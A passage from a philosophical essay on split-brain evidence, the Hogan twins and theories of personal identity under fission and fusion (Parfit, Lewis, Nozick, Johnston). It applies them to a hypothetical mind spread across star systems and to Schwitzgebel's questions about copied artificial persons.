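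Volz and colleagues rely on two older experiments for their view that there are two streams of consciousness. In one, patients could remember two visual sequences at once, one on each side, whereas people with intact brains could not. In the other, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, but dividing it did not help people with intact brains. These experiments show that the hemispheres can work independently, but this need not mean that they have separate consciousness. De Haan and colleagues point out that each hemisphere of an ordinary brain also tracks moving objects on its own side independently, although the person seems to see them all.

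A better test would have each hemisphere make a choice. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking a patient to pick one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, which a scanner could detect in each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres were two independent agents, they would often choose differently. Their 2020 review concluded that the existing evidence could not settle whether consciousness is divided.

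Later results still disagree. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, again concluded that conscious processes remain unified while automatic ones are split. According to the abstracts for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Miller has since given a computerised version of Pinto's 2017 task, with eye tracking, to some patients in Germany and found no sign of unified control. Both teams may have measured their patients correctly, because Pinto's had lived with a divided brain for at least a decade, whereas the German patients had their operations in the last few years.

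### One centimetre of fibres

One of the German patients, a man known as BT, had his operation at 22. The surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, which made it dangerous to continue. This left about a centimetre of fibres at the very back, in the splenium, which usually connects visual areas.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared BT with three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Each patient did simple bedside tasks in two versions, one in which the hemisphere that received the information could also give the answer, and one in which the hemispheres had to share information. For example, an experimenter touches a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient shows the place with the thumb of the same hand or shows the matching place on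 the other hand. A patient who succeeds only with the same hand can feel the touch and understand the task, so the failure must be in transferring information between the hemispheres.

The researchers expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others, because the fibres for touch normally cross further forward. Each cell in the table gives the number of correct answers when one hemisphere could do the task alone, followed by the number when the two had to cooperate.

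| Task | BT, splenium intact | NR, complete section | TJ, complete section | LJ, complete section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers seen to one side | 4/4, then 4/4 | 4/5, then 2/5 | 3/3, then 0/3 | Not completed |
| Showing where a touch fell | 10/10, then 10/10 | 7/8, then 3/8 | 26/26, then 4/30 | 3/4, then 0/3 |
| Naming an object by touch | 5/5, then 4/5 | 5/5, then 3/5 | 6/6, then 0/1 | 4/5, then 1/5 |
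| Copying a pattern with blocks | 8/8, then 8/8 | 8/8, then 8/8 | 5/6, then 0/2 | Not tested |
| Making gestures on spoken command | 6/6, then 6/6 | 6/6, then 5/6 | 3/3, then 4/12 | 3/4, then 0/3 |

BT also judged correctly in nine of ten trials whether the experimenters were showing the same number of fingers on both sides. NR was correct in four of ten, which is no better than guessing.

When the experimenters put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, although she could locate touches on that hand with its thumb. She could not arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand and said there was something wrong with her vision, but she then made most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. She followed only four of twelve spoken commands with her left hand but copied all nine gestures when she could watch the experimenter, so neither weakness nor lack of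 effort explains her mistakes.

Some of this evidence is much weaker than the rest. TJ's score of 4 out of 30 on touch, against 26 out of 26, is hard to explain without a disconnection. NR's case is less clear because he did well with both hands on two tasks and named three of five objects in his left hand, narrowly missing the threshold for doing better than chance. His family said he had practised similar block tasks in rehabilitation. The experimenters stopped some tests after two or three failures to spare the patients frustration, and they tested no patient both before and after the operation. BT's ten out of ten on touch is strong evidence that information crossed, but easy bedside tasks could miss a subtler deficit.

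The brain scans are consistent with the behaviour. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, studied functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. Petrova (2025) reports in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* that they scanned six patients at rest, four with complete section and two with partial section, and compared them with 100 healthy adults. After complete section, connectivity between the hemispheres fell sharply, and most of the brain's large networks were largely confined to one side. One of the partial patients had about 62 per cent of the corpus callosum left and BT had about 10 per cent, but in both, the hemispheres were synchronised almost as closely as in healthy people. This included networks for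 attention and higher-order thought, which a few fibres at the back would not be expected to synchronise according to the old map of the corpus callosum.

Functional connectivity is a correlation, however, so a shared cause can produce it. Santander and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of them with complete section, at rest and during 15 minutes of film. Watching the film increased synchrony between the hemispheres well beyond the sensory areas. Two strangers watching the same film would also show some matching brain activity. In Dennett's story, his brain and its computer duplicate matched almost perfectly while neither affected the other. BT's case is more convincing because his hemispheres were far more synchronised at rest than those of the patients with complete section, who also had one body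 and common inputs.

The main uncertainty is whether BT succeeded because his brain had time to adapt. He took the full set of tests about seven years after surgery, while the other three patients had 6 to 34 months to adapt. An earlier patient with only the splenium left showed selective disconnections when tested within six months. BT's brain may therefore have rerouted signals through the surviving fibres, and Miller suspects that this happens mostly in the first year. But nobody tested BT in that year, so he might never have had a disconnection. Time alone is unlikely to explain his success, because one of Pinto's patients still could not compare pictures across the two sides at least ten years after losing the whole corpus callosum.

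The amount of remaining tissue may matter too. Another patient with disconnections may have kept a smaller piece of splenium than BT. Bekir and colleagues suggest there could be a threshold below which the remaining fibres cannot support reorganisation. They also note that cutting from front to back may leave the brain better able to compensate than cutting in the other direction. With one patient at about 10 per cent and no measured series below that, we cannot yet say where a threshold lies or how sharp it is.

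### How many minds in one skull

The tests gave philosophers a real case in which the ordinary ways of counting minds conflict. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that a split-brain patient has no whole number of minds. In his view, the right hemisphere does too much, including recognising objects and choosing suitable responses, to be an unconscious machine attached to a conscious left hemisphere. The hemispheres are too poorly connected in the experiments to make a single mind, but the patient's ordinary life is too well coordinated for there to be two. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes him as writing that "the idea of a single person" is in difficulties.

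Nagel also considered whether there is one mind in everyday life and two during the experiments. He found it far-fetched that entering a laboratory could create a mind. Schechter agrees, because the hemispheres are physically disconnected all the time. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the idea is less strange if a mind is a pattern of activity, since a pattern can appear suddenly. But it is hard to explain what would keep the pattern whole in everyday life, when the hemispheres are still disconnected. Shared sights and sounds might partly explain it, as the film experiment suggests, but two people can also see and hear the same things without having one mind.

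Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. She calls the thinker associated with the right hemisphere R and the one associated with the left L. L does almost all the talking and says "I" about everything the body does. L may say "I didn't mean to do that" about something R did, but it never says that somebody else did it. This is a difficulty for her view, because we might expect two thinkers who share a body to notice each other.

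Schechter explains this through the ways people normally tell themselves apart from others. I know from the inside where my own limbs are, and my intentions move only my own body. Neither fact helps L tell itself apart from R, because they share a body. When the left hand does something L did not intend, L has no more reason to infer a second thinker than someone with an addiction has after doing what they had resolved not to do. L can also attribute odd behaviour to the operation. Schechter argues that being a person requires being able to distinguish oneself from other thinkers and to think of oneself as the object of their thoughts. R and L can each distinguish the whole patient from other people, but they cannot distinguish themselves from each other, so she says on The Brains Blog that together they make up one person.

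Her case needs separate support for two claims, that there are two thinkers and that persons must be able to tell themselves apart. Pinto would deny the first claim, and someone who accepts it might still deny the second. If two people wrongly believed that they were one, it seems possible that they would still be two. Schechter must reply that R and L's inability to tell themselves apart is so deep that they can never relate to each other as persons do. R cannot feel embarrassed in front of L, for instance. This reply is more plausible if being a person is partly social than if it only requires having a mind.

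The neuroscientist Christof Koch uses integrated information theory to draw a sharper line. The theory uses Φ to measure a system's causal power over itself, beyond that of its separate parts, and holds that when systems overlap, only the one with the greatest Φ is conscious. In a normal brain, that system extends across both hemispheres. Its Φ falls as a surgeon cuts the fibres between them, until cutting a few more takes it below the Φ of a single hemisphere. Koch thinks one mind becomes two at that point. He thinks that patients with complete section have two minds and that BT still has one. He also sees BT's case as support for the idea that everyday experience depends on the back of the cortex, because BT's surviving fibres connect regions there.

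In an earlier version of the theory, a little unity remained after the split. *An information integration theory of consciousness* describes a simple model in which cutting the connection between the halves replaced one large integrated system with two smaller ones. A third system, with much lower Φ, still included both halves and the deeper structures that fed them. In Koch's version, this third system has no experience of its own because it overlaps with systems that have higher Φ.

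The patients' results fit Koch's theory, but they don't confirm the sudden split. They would fit equally well if unity declined gradually and a tenth of the fibres were enough for BT to pass every test he was given. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole human brain, so BT's behaviour is the only evidence of whether he is above the threshold for a single mind. Koch's theory also implies that losing a few fibres would change how many minds there are, which is the kind of jump Chalmers found implausible when he imagined replacing a brain's neurons. Among other theories, global workspace theory seems to imply two minds, since each hemisphere has its own frontal region for broadcasting information, while recurrent processing theory allows one mind to have experiences it cannot combine.

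### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the deep structures that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Unlike split-brain patients, who have lost a connection within one brain, the Hogans have an extra connection between two.

Their family and journalists have described signs that the twins share sensations. One twin can reportedly say what the other is looking at while her own eyes are covered. When Krista ate ketchup, which Tatiana dislikes, Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue. When the twins were small, doctors flashed a light into one girl's eyes and recorded a response in the other's brain. Yet the girls have different tastes and characters, and each speaks for herself.

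The philosopher Tom Cochrane argued in *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2021) that the twins share some of their experiences, meaning that a single experience can belong to both of them while they remain two subjects. He accepts that practical tests can't establish this directly, and relies instead on evidence that the brain processes particular contents in particular places. If Krista's brain processes the sight of a toy and Tatiana's brain uses the result, they may share a single visual experience.

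A less surprising possibility is that the bridge carries signals from Krista's eyes to Tatiana's own visual cortex, producing a second experience much like the first. The flashing light doesn't favour Cochrane's reading over this one, since duplication would also produce a response in the second brain. It would help to know whether Tatiana's visual areas represent the toy when she reports it, or only Krista's do.

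Too little testing has been published to answer such questions. Most of what philosophers know about the twins comes from a magazine article and television documentaries, not from controlled experiments like those on split-brain patients. The sisters are always side by side, so an experimenter would also have to rule out cross-cueing through small movements that one girl feels the other make. The twins do show that a neural connection between two people need not make them one person. Unlike Schechter's R and L, each twin can think and talk about the other as someone else.

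### From patients to Ana's groups

The operation changes how much information a patient's hemispheres can exchange and by which route, but it does not move them farther apart, so distance cannot explain any of these results. This supports the view that Ana's mind does not divide at stage 2, when engineers move her devices apart but keep every signal and its timing.

For stage 3, the evidence about capacity is encouraging. A tenth of the corpus callosum is very roughly 20 million fibres. If each carried ten impulses a second, BT's hemispheres would exchange 200 million impulses a second, whereas Pinto put the exchange in a fully divided brain at about one bit. Some rate between these figures is enough for everything the bedside tests measure. Laser links between Ana's regional groups could carry far more than BT's fibres, but the signals would arrive late. None of the operations adds a delay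 of hours or years to a high-capacity connection, so the patients are poor evidence about whether groups around different stars could share experiences. That depends on the time window within which the parts of one experience must affect one another.

The patients are better evidence about what summaries can do. Ana's groups exchange reports of their activity, much as one hemisphere may pass on where something was but not what it looked like. LB's answers were right but depended on silent counting. If two of Ana's groups agreed on plans and described the same past, that would show that their summaries were good, but not that they shared any experience.

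The groups would also lack most of what still connects a split-brain patient's hemispheres. They would not share a brainstem, see the same room through the same eyes, or feel the same body move. If their sensors and machinery were separate, each group could tell its own actions from the others', so Schechter's reason for counting two minds as one person would not apply. They would be more like the Hogan twins, except that the twins' connection is immediate.

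BT's recovery suggests that the timing of a test could matter. If Ana's devices learn as neurons do, a few surviving links between two groups might gradually take over the functions of the lost ones, provided the groups were close enough for signals to arrive in time. A test might then show two separate systems soon after the engineers cut the other links, but only one some years later.

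## When one mind becomes several

Once Ana's regional groups run on their own at stage 3, more than one being may have a claim to be her. Suppose there are two groups, one near the Sun and one near Proxima Centauri, and each has enough devices to carry on Ana's memories, plans and character without the other. Each group remembers her childhood and believes it is Ana, but if there was only ever one of her, at least one group is wrong.

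Derek Parfit argued in *Personal Identity* (1971) that a person who divides can lose her identity and still keep everything that matters in survival, so the loss need not trouble her. Most later work on division responds to that argument.

### Parfit's argument

The case comes from David Wiggins. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body, and each person who wakes up has the man's character and seems to remember his life. In Parfit's 1984 version, which the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* describe, the bodies belong to the man's two brothers, whose own brains are fatally injured. Applied to Ana while she still has a living brain, the argument goes like this:

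1. Ana would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into a new body and the person who woke had her memories and character.
2. People have survived the destruction of half their brain. So Ana would also survive if surgeons moved one hemisphere successfully and destroyed the other.
3. Now suppose the surgeons move both hemispheres successfully. Ana is related to each person who wakes exactly as she would have been to a sole survivor. The only difference is that the other person exists too.
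4. Ana cannot be both people, because they are two and she is one. Nothing makes her one of them rather than the other.
5. Her relation to a sole survivor would have contained everything that matters in survival. Her relation to each of the two people therefore contains it too, although she is not identical with either.
6. So identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit thought it would be strange if a double success amounted to a failure. He imagines a man who hears of a drug that would double his remaining years and who regards taking it as death. Regarding division as death is much the same mistake, because division also gives a person extra years to live, though they run side by side. A person can lose her identity by multiplying as well as by dying, but Parfit argues that treating these alike is "to confuse nought with two".

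Most animalists reject the first step, because they think a brain transplant only moves an organ from one person to another. Parfit concedes that he would need a different case to persuade them. Ana's groups are not such a case, because animalists think she never went with the devices. The step about hemispheres is also doubtful for real brains, because the two halves differ in what they can do and share a single lower brain. Engineers could avoid that problem by giving each of Ana's groups whatever it needs.

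One could also argue that Ana could be both people. Perhaps the operation leaves one person with two bodies and a divided mind, or the two people together make up Ana, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown. Parfit did not find these descriptions absurd, but he thought they changed the concept of a person for little gain. If the two together are Ana, and the group near the Sun attacks and destroys the group near Proxima Centauri, it is unclear whether two people fought or three, whether the killing was murder or suicide, and how many people remain. It is simpler to say that there were two people and to describe their relation to Ana in a new way.

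Someone who still thinks identity is what matters has to explain what is missing when Ana divides. On Parfit's account, a later person is Ana if that person has the right psychological relation to her and is the only one who does. *What Matters in Survival* writes this as PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity, R is the psychological relation and U is uniqueness. If division is as bad as death, R must be worthless without U. Parfit argued that the existence of a second successor does not change the intrinsic nature of Ana's relation to the first, so it can hardly destroy all the value of that relation.

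But some relations lose value when they are shared. Michael Woods suggested to Parfit that division might be bad because it brings too much, so that multiplying threatens a person's integrity. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit allowed that division might therefore be a little worse than ordinary survival. He added that being married twice is perhaps not quite as good as being married once, but that it would be absurd to say it amounts to staying single. This seems right. The two people who result from division may quarrel over a house or a husband, but that is a much smaller loss than death.

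Parfit examines Ana's relation to each later person separately, but most people care whether *anyone* alive later will be them. Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, argues that Parfit's original argument fails against this version of the ordinary view. He then develops it into an argument that succeeds.

### The physics exam

To show that one person's mind could divide, Parfit imagines that he can disconnect his hemispheres at will and that either half can reconnect them. Near the end of an exam, he sees two ways of tackling the last question. He divides his mind, works on one method with each half, and then reunites the halves to write up the better answer. The exam is in maths in the 1971 paper and in physics in *Reasons and Persons*, where he divides his mind for ten of the last fifteen minutes.

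Parfit imagines dividing his mind to work on two calculations at once. He does not experience the division in either stream of consciousness. Each seems to continue the single stream before it, except that he loses half his visual field, along with feeling in and control over half his body. In the stream that controls his right hand, he remembers giving that hand the longer calculation. He can see his left hand writing but is not aware of the thinking behind it, and he may wonder how he is getting on in the other stream. After the reunion, he suddenly seems to remember working out each calculation without being aware of the other. Parfit concludes that a mental history could be like a river with islands rather than a canal with a single channel.

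Derek Parfit imagined a person who divides his mind to work on an exam problem in two ways, then reunites it. Parfit thought it natural to say that only one person sat the exam, because the mind soon reunited and there was only one body. But if the halves lived in separate bodies at opposite ends of the earth, and might not recognise each other if they met, he thought it would be intolerable to deny that they were two people. Between these extremes there is no obvious point at which one person becomes two.

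Suppose the engineers break the link between Ana's groups for an hour, intending to restore it. Her groups never shared a body, so the only reason left to count them as one person during that hour is that they will be reunited. If the link can never be restored, that reason is gone, even though everything that happened during the hour is the same. Anyone who thinks there is always a definite number of persons must say either that a later event determined how many there were or that there were two during the hour either way. Parfit can say that we know everything about the hour once we know which experiences occurred and how they were related, and that how many persons we count is a choice of description.

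### Relation R and its degrees

The relation Parfit thought mattered, *relation R*, is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. A person at one time and a person at another may have thousands of direct connections between them, such as memories and intentions, or only one. Parfit calls connectedness strong when the number of direct connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity requires a chain of connectedness in which every link is strong.

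Psychological connectedness comes in degrees, whereas continuity either holds or fails once we fix how strong each link in the chain must be. Parfit shows the difference with imaginary beings who reproduce by dividing. Each is as close to its immediate successors as you are to yourself tomorrow. After many divisions, a being may remember nothing of the ancestor that began the family tree and share none of its plans or traits. The two are then still continuous, because an unbroken chain links them, but they are no longer connected. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more in survival, and the case supports him, since it is hard to see why the ancestor should look forward to that distant life as its own.

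Ana's two groups are each continuous with her but not with each other. As Parfit (1993) noted, continuity is transitive only when followed in a single direction through time. Tracing it back from one group to Ana and then forward to the other does not make the two groups continuous.

The requirement about causes matters because the groups send each other reports. Parfit imagines a climber who is knocked unconscious and later learns from his companion what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but he is not remembering it, because his apparent memory comes from the companion's account. Similarly, if the group near the Sun reads that the other group watched a comet, and centuries later seems to remember the comet, its apparent memory comes from the report.

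That verdict relies on the ordinary sense of "memory", which requires the normal cause. To show that an unusual cause might be just as good, Parfit describes an artificial eye that sends the usual signals along the optic nerve. We might refuse to call the result seeing, but it would be just as good as seeing. Similarly, he says, psychological continuity with an unusual cause may be as good as personal identity, even if we refuse to call it identity.

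Division also requires new ways of describing memory and intention. If the group near Proxima Centauri is not Ana, it cannot, strictly speaking, remember her first day at school. Parfit therefore defines *quasi-memory*, which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. The definition answers the old objection that memory cannot explain identity because the idea of memory already assumes identity.

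Intentions work in the same way. Before the groups separate, Ana can intend to finish her book as one of them and learn to sail as the other. She doesn't have to persuade anyone, as she would if she wanted a friend to write the book, because each group will find that it already has the intention. But Parfit notes that if Ana is torn between duty and desire, she cannot solve the problem by assigning duty to one group and pleasure to the other, because the group with the duty will face the same temptation.

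### Lewis's two people

David Lewis accepted that relation R is what matters and tried to show that identity matters too. He treated a person as a whole spread out in time and made up of *person-stages*, which are brief portions of a life. A person is the largest collection of stages that are all R-related to one another. When Ana divides, the stages before the split belong to two such collections. So there were two people all along, who shared every stage until the split, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. *Survival and Identity*, a set of lecture notes on Lewis, explains why he can still say that we count one person before the split. We usually count people by whether they share their present stage, and at that point the two people do.

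Parfit objected that this does not make the two answers agree. Suppose that one of the two people, C1, dies soon after the split, while the other, C2, lives for many years. The shared stage before the split is R-related to C2's stages many years later. If R is what matters, C1 has what matters in survival. But those later stages are not stages of C1, so C1 is not identical to anyone alive then.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that C1 could not have wanted specifically C1 to survive. The shared stage does the thinking for both people, and a single thought cannot be one selfish wish on behalf of C1 and a different one on behalf of C2. The most they can wish is "let us survive", which might mean that at least one of them should survive or that all of them should. Lewis thought that people in this situation mainly have the weaker wish. C2's survival satisfies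 that wish, though not the stronger one, and since C1 had the same wish as C2, C1 also got what he wanted.

Lewis tested this with a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis treats this as a division at the moment of recording, after which one person dies and the other wakes up later. Anyone who is happy with the policy is content if at least one of the people sharing their present stage survives.

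That reply keeps the words of the ordinary view but gives up much of its content. C1's wish comes true because somebody else lives on, which is close to what Parfit had claimed. Theodore Sider's *All the World's a Stage* objects to Parfit that concern for others seems quite unlike everyday concern for oneself, and then examines Lewis's response to Parfit. Sider proposes that a person is a single stage, and that "Ana will be near the Sun" is true if a suitably related stage is there later. "Ana will be near the Sun" and "Ana will be near Proxima Centauri" are then both true, without requiring that two people shared her childhood.

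Lewis's account also makes the number of people who exist now depend on what happens later. Parfit compares this to saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. The physics exam is a harder case for the account, because the stages in one stream are not R-related to those in the other. If Lewis's definition applies without exceptions, ten minutes of divided thought mean that two people sat the exam and had shared a life since birth.

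### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a later being is Ana if it grows out of her in the right way and continues her more closely than anything else does. He illustrated the idea with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose a few members keep meeting in Istanbul, believing that the rest are dead. They seem to be the Vienna Circle. If they learn that a larger group has been meeting in America, they must accept that that group has the better claim.

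If the group near the Sun kept most of Ana's devices and memories, Nozick's theory would make that group Ana. If the groups were equally close to her, neither would be Ana. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, writes that the theory allows human beings to divide but not persons. Slors argues that the theory is still metaphysical, although this distinction might suggest that Nozick made "person" a merely practical notion. In Slors's view, the theory is externalist, meaning that facts outside a being help determine who that being is.

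Nozick's closest-continuer theory is awkward when the candidates are far apart. Suppose the group near the Sun is Ana, and an explosion destroys it. The group near Proxima Centauri is now her closest continuer, so it becomes Ana. But it cannot learn of the explosion for 4.24 years, and under relativity there is no single time at which it becomes Ana. For about 8.5 years at Proxima Centauri, observers moving at different speeds would disagree about whether the explosion had happened yet. A defender of Nozick could say that an event counts towards a being's identity only if it can already have affected that being. But even then, the group would become Ana without changing in any way it could notice.

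Forbidding branching instead can lead to a contradiction. The rule that Parfit sketched in 1971 excludes only a rival who is alive at the same time as one of the two people being compared. Suppose the group near the Sun perishes 100 years after the split. In year 101 the group near Proxima Centauri has no rival, so under that rule it is Ana. It is also the same person as the Proxima group of year 99. Since identity is transitive, the Proxima group of year 99 was Ana too, which the rule excludes because that group had an equal rival. The criterion therefore has to exclude any branching between the two times, even if the rival has since died. Ana's identity then ends at the split and does not return when one group dies.

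### Johnston's reply

Mark Johnston accepted that Ana could reasonably care about both groups, but he denied that this shows anything about ordinary life. According to *Johnston on fission* (2004), a critical discussion of his work, he held that division makes identity indeterminate. It is neither true nor false that Ana is the group near the Sun, and the same goes for the other group. Neither group is definitely someone else, so she can extend her self-concern to both. Ordinary life doesn't involve this indeterminacy, so identity can still matter there.

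Someone might similarly love a child whose parentage nobody could settle, and we would not conclude that being someone's parent never matters. Parfit can answer that Ana's reason to care about the groups must come from something about them, and that relation R is the obvious candidate, since she has it in ordinary survival too. The dispute is over whether a rare case reveals the basis of ordinary concern or only how far people can sensibly extend it. Johnston's position is consistent, but he has to explain why doubtful identity should deserve as much concern as certain identity.

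*Johnston on fission* also disputes Johnston's other claims. Johnston thought it arbitrary to escape the puzzle by giving up the idea that identity is *intrinsic*, meaning that whether someone survives a process depends only on the process itself and not on what happens elsewhere. The paper rejects this charge and denies that division makes identity indeterminate. It adds that even if division has no lessons for our actual values, Johnston gives the wrong reason why.

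### A thousand years of drift

The groups are almost exactly alike when they separate, but they will become less alike over time. Suppose each starts with the same 10,000 memories of particular experiences in Ana's life before the split, and every century forgets a fifth of those it still has, independently of the other group. After *t* centuries, each group keeps 0.8^*t* of the original memories, and the share that both keep is 0.8^*t* × 0.8^*t* = 0.64^*t*. The last column below gives the number of memories that at least one group has kept.

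| Centuries apart | Memories each group keeps | Memories both groups keep | Memories at least one group keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 6,400 | 9,600 |
| 3 | 5,120 | 2,621 | 7,619 |
| 5 | 3,277 | 1,074 | 5,480 |
| 10 | 1,074 | 115 | 2,032 |
| 20 | 115 | 1 | 229 |

Each group loses only about six in every million of these memories a day, so it is strongly connected from one day to the next. After 1,000 years both groups are still continuous with Ana, although each has lost almost nine-tenths of her memories. She would have lost as many if she had lived for 1,000 years without dividing. Division also makes the groups increasingly different from each other, and by then they share 115 of the original memories.

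The groups exchange summaries once a year, so each may know a great deal about the other. If the summaries are written reports, this knowledge is like the climber's knowledge of the shout. The engineers could instead send and install memories, so that each group quasi-remembered what the other had done. At ten memories a year, each group would receive 10,000 in 1,000 years, as many as the two shared at the start. Regular exchanges of memories could slow the drift a good deal, though each group would forget some of what it received.

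The rival accounts describe the same history differently.

| Account | When equal groups separate | After 1,000 years apart | If they then rejoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Ana is best described as neither group, but she has what matters in both | Continuity remains, but most connections have gone | Two people fuse, and what matters survives to some degree |
| Lewis | Two people who shared every earlier stage part | Each group contains a series of overlapping people, if fading connections end a person | People who lived apart begin to share stages |
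| Nozick | Neither group is Ana | Neither is Ana, unless one has become clearly closer to her | The single being that results may be Ana |
| Johnston | There is no definite answer, and Ana can care about both | Forgetting does not by itself settle the answer | There is probably no definite answer for either group |

Lewis had considered drift through the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. He thought it should be literally true that such a man would be a different person "after one and a half centuries or so". Suppose two stages belong to one person only if the later one keeps at least half of the earlier one's memories, and that Methuselah loses a fifth of his remaining memories each century. Then no person lasts longer than about 310 years. At every moment one person ends and another begins, but all the persons who overlap at a given time share a single stage, so we would count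 them as one.

Parfit preferred to say that one person can care less about her distant future. The reason is that less of what she is now, including her hopes, loves and ideals, will survive into it, not that it is far away. If relation R is what matters, it cannot be irrational for concern to weaken as R weakens. On the day of the split, Ana could therefore care deeply about both groups' next decade and only moderately about their tenth century.

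### Reunion

Rejoining the groups after an hour would be like the end of the exam. Rejoining them after 1,000 years would be what Parfit calls fusion, in which two people become one. In his examples, if one person likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the person they become can have both tastes and both plans. If one hates red hair and always votes Labour, and the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the person they become will be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter.

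Some people would regard fusion as death. Parfit thought that only the very self-satisfied would see it that way merely because some of their characteristics changed, since many people welcome treatments with the same effect. Partners could choose each other as carefully as people choose whom to marry, perhaps after a trial fusion. His case is weaker for fusion than for division, because fusion removes some of what each person was. In a later reply, he accepted that the example raises many doubts and said he had given it little more than a glance.

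The table of memories suggests that reunion would look different to Ana and to the groups. Ten centuries after the split, each group has 1,074 of her memories, and the merged being could have 2,032, so Ana's connection with the future would nearly double in a day. But the groups would have to combine ten centuries of separate experience, and they may have come to disagree about things that matter deeply to them. Each might see the merger as a loss of itself, even though it restores more of Ana.

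On Nozick's theory, the merged being might be Ana because it has no rival. This is possible only if she can stop existing and start again. Parfit discusses a watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. On one view, the watch did not exist during that month, yet the owner gets the same watch back. If people can also have such gaps, Ana returns after ten centuries in which nobody was Ana. Otherwise, the merged being is someone new with many of her memories.

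### Promises, punishment and rights

Eric Schwitzgebel has asked what happens to moral rules when copying becomes routine, using examples of artificial minds that he assumes for the sake of argument to be conscious persons. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, he imagines Shriya, who dies while parachuting and whose friends restore her from a backup made five months earlier. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she will have to retake a knitting course. If the backup were ten years old, she would lose much more, and if it came from when she was five, restoring it would hardly seem to bring her back at all. He suggests that death for such a being comes in degrees.

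Suppose Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China. The restored Shriya does not remember the promise and dreads the trip. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old but not if it is five years old. But memory may be the wrong measure. People are bound by promises they have forgotten, because forgetting does not weaken the claim of the person who relied on the promise. If Ana borrowed money before the split, her creditor has a reason to ask for it back even after both groups have forgotten the loan, but no right to receive the full sum twice.

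It is harder to decide whether to punish the restored Shriya for a crime Shriya committed in July. She can point out that a copy made in March and woken at once would be innocent of it. Her own case differs only because her friends waited before waking her. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post replied that people could commit crimes freely if restoring a backup let them escape punishment, and suggested dividing a sentence among several copies. The reader's objection explains why punishing the restored Shriya might deter others, but not why she would deserve it.

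Parfit had raised the question of desert with a copy called Backup, whom a judge sentences to life in prison for a crime that Parfit committed before Backup existed. Backup protests that he did not choose to resemble Parfit, and most people would call him innocent because he is not Parfit. But a reductionist thinks that being Parfit consists only in psychological connections with their normal cause. If only a deeper fact could make someone deserve punishment, and there is no such fact, then nobody deserves it. Someone who finds that too extreme can hold instead that psychological connections carry some guilt. Each of Ana's groups would then be partly answerable for what she did, and less so as the connections faded.

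Guilt would be almost impossible to assign among beings who constantly divide and merge. Parfit imagined creatures who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Each individual lasts half a year, so "I" covers too little time to be useful. But chains of continuity soon link almost everyone, and everybody alive before one date may be an ancestor, in this sense, of everybody alive after another. If guilt passed along these chains, the whole population would be guilty of every ancient crime.

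Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, argues that individual rights depend on being able to count stable persons, and that beings who divide and merge at will break that assumption. In *New in Draft*, which excerpts the paper, he imagines a rich artificial person who makes a million duplicates just before an election. If each duplicate deserves equal rights, each should have a vote. A seven-year waiting period would only postpone the problem. Limiting each person to one division a year would still let the population double annually, growing about 1,000-fold in a decade. An earlier post, *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), adds merging, so that a million individuals could each claim a vote and a welfare payment, then merge into one person who enjoys all the benefits.

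Schwitzgebel also asks whether a mind that runs at a hundredth of normal speed should have a hundredth of a vote. A mind slowed enough to stretch from the Sun to Proxima Centauri would experience about a twentieth of a second between elections held four years apart.

The death of a day-old duplicate seems a small loss if the other survives. Schwitzgebel considers whether only difference matters, so that a death is worse the more the dead person differed from the survivor. But he also imagines duplicates who have lived apart for 20 years and remained almost exactly alike. The husband or wife of the one who dies has lost the person they loved, even though a similar person lives elsewhere. This gives Ana's groups a reason to mourn each other that her memories alone would not.

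Schwitzgebel suggests that lawmakers might impose humanlike costs and delays on reproduction by artificial persons. This could restrain beings who divide to gain votes or money, but it would not address cases like Ana's, whose groups separated because light took too long to travel between them.

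## When minds are only partly joined

At stage 4, the engineers bring some of Ana's separate groups close enough together for signals to pass between them within one conscious moment, and restore part of the old wiring. Each group can now use some of what the others process as directly as its own results, but it still has to be told the rest. Split-brain patients and the Hogan twins may be real examples of this, but the evidence about them is disputed. An imagined system is easier to reason about because its inventors can specify how its parts are connected.

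### The ancillary mind

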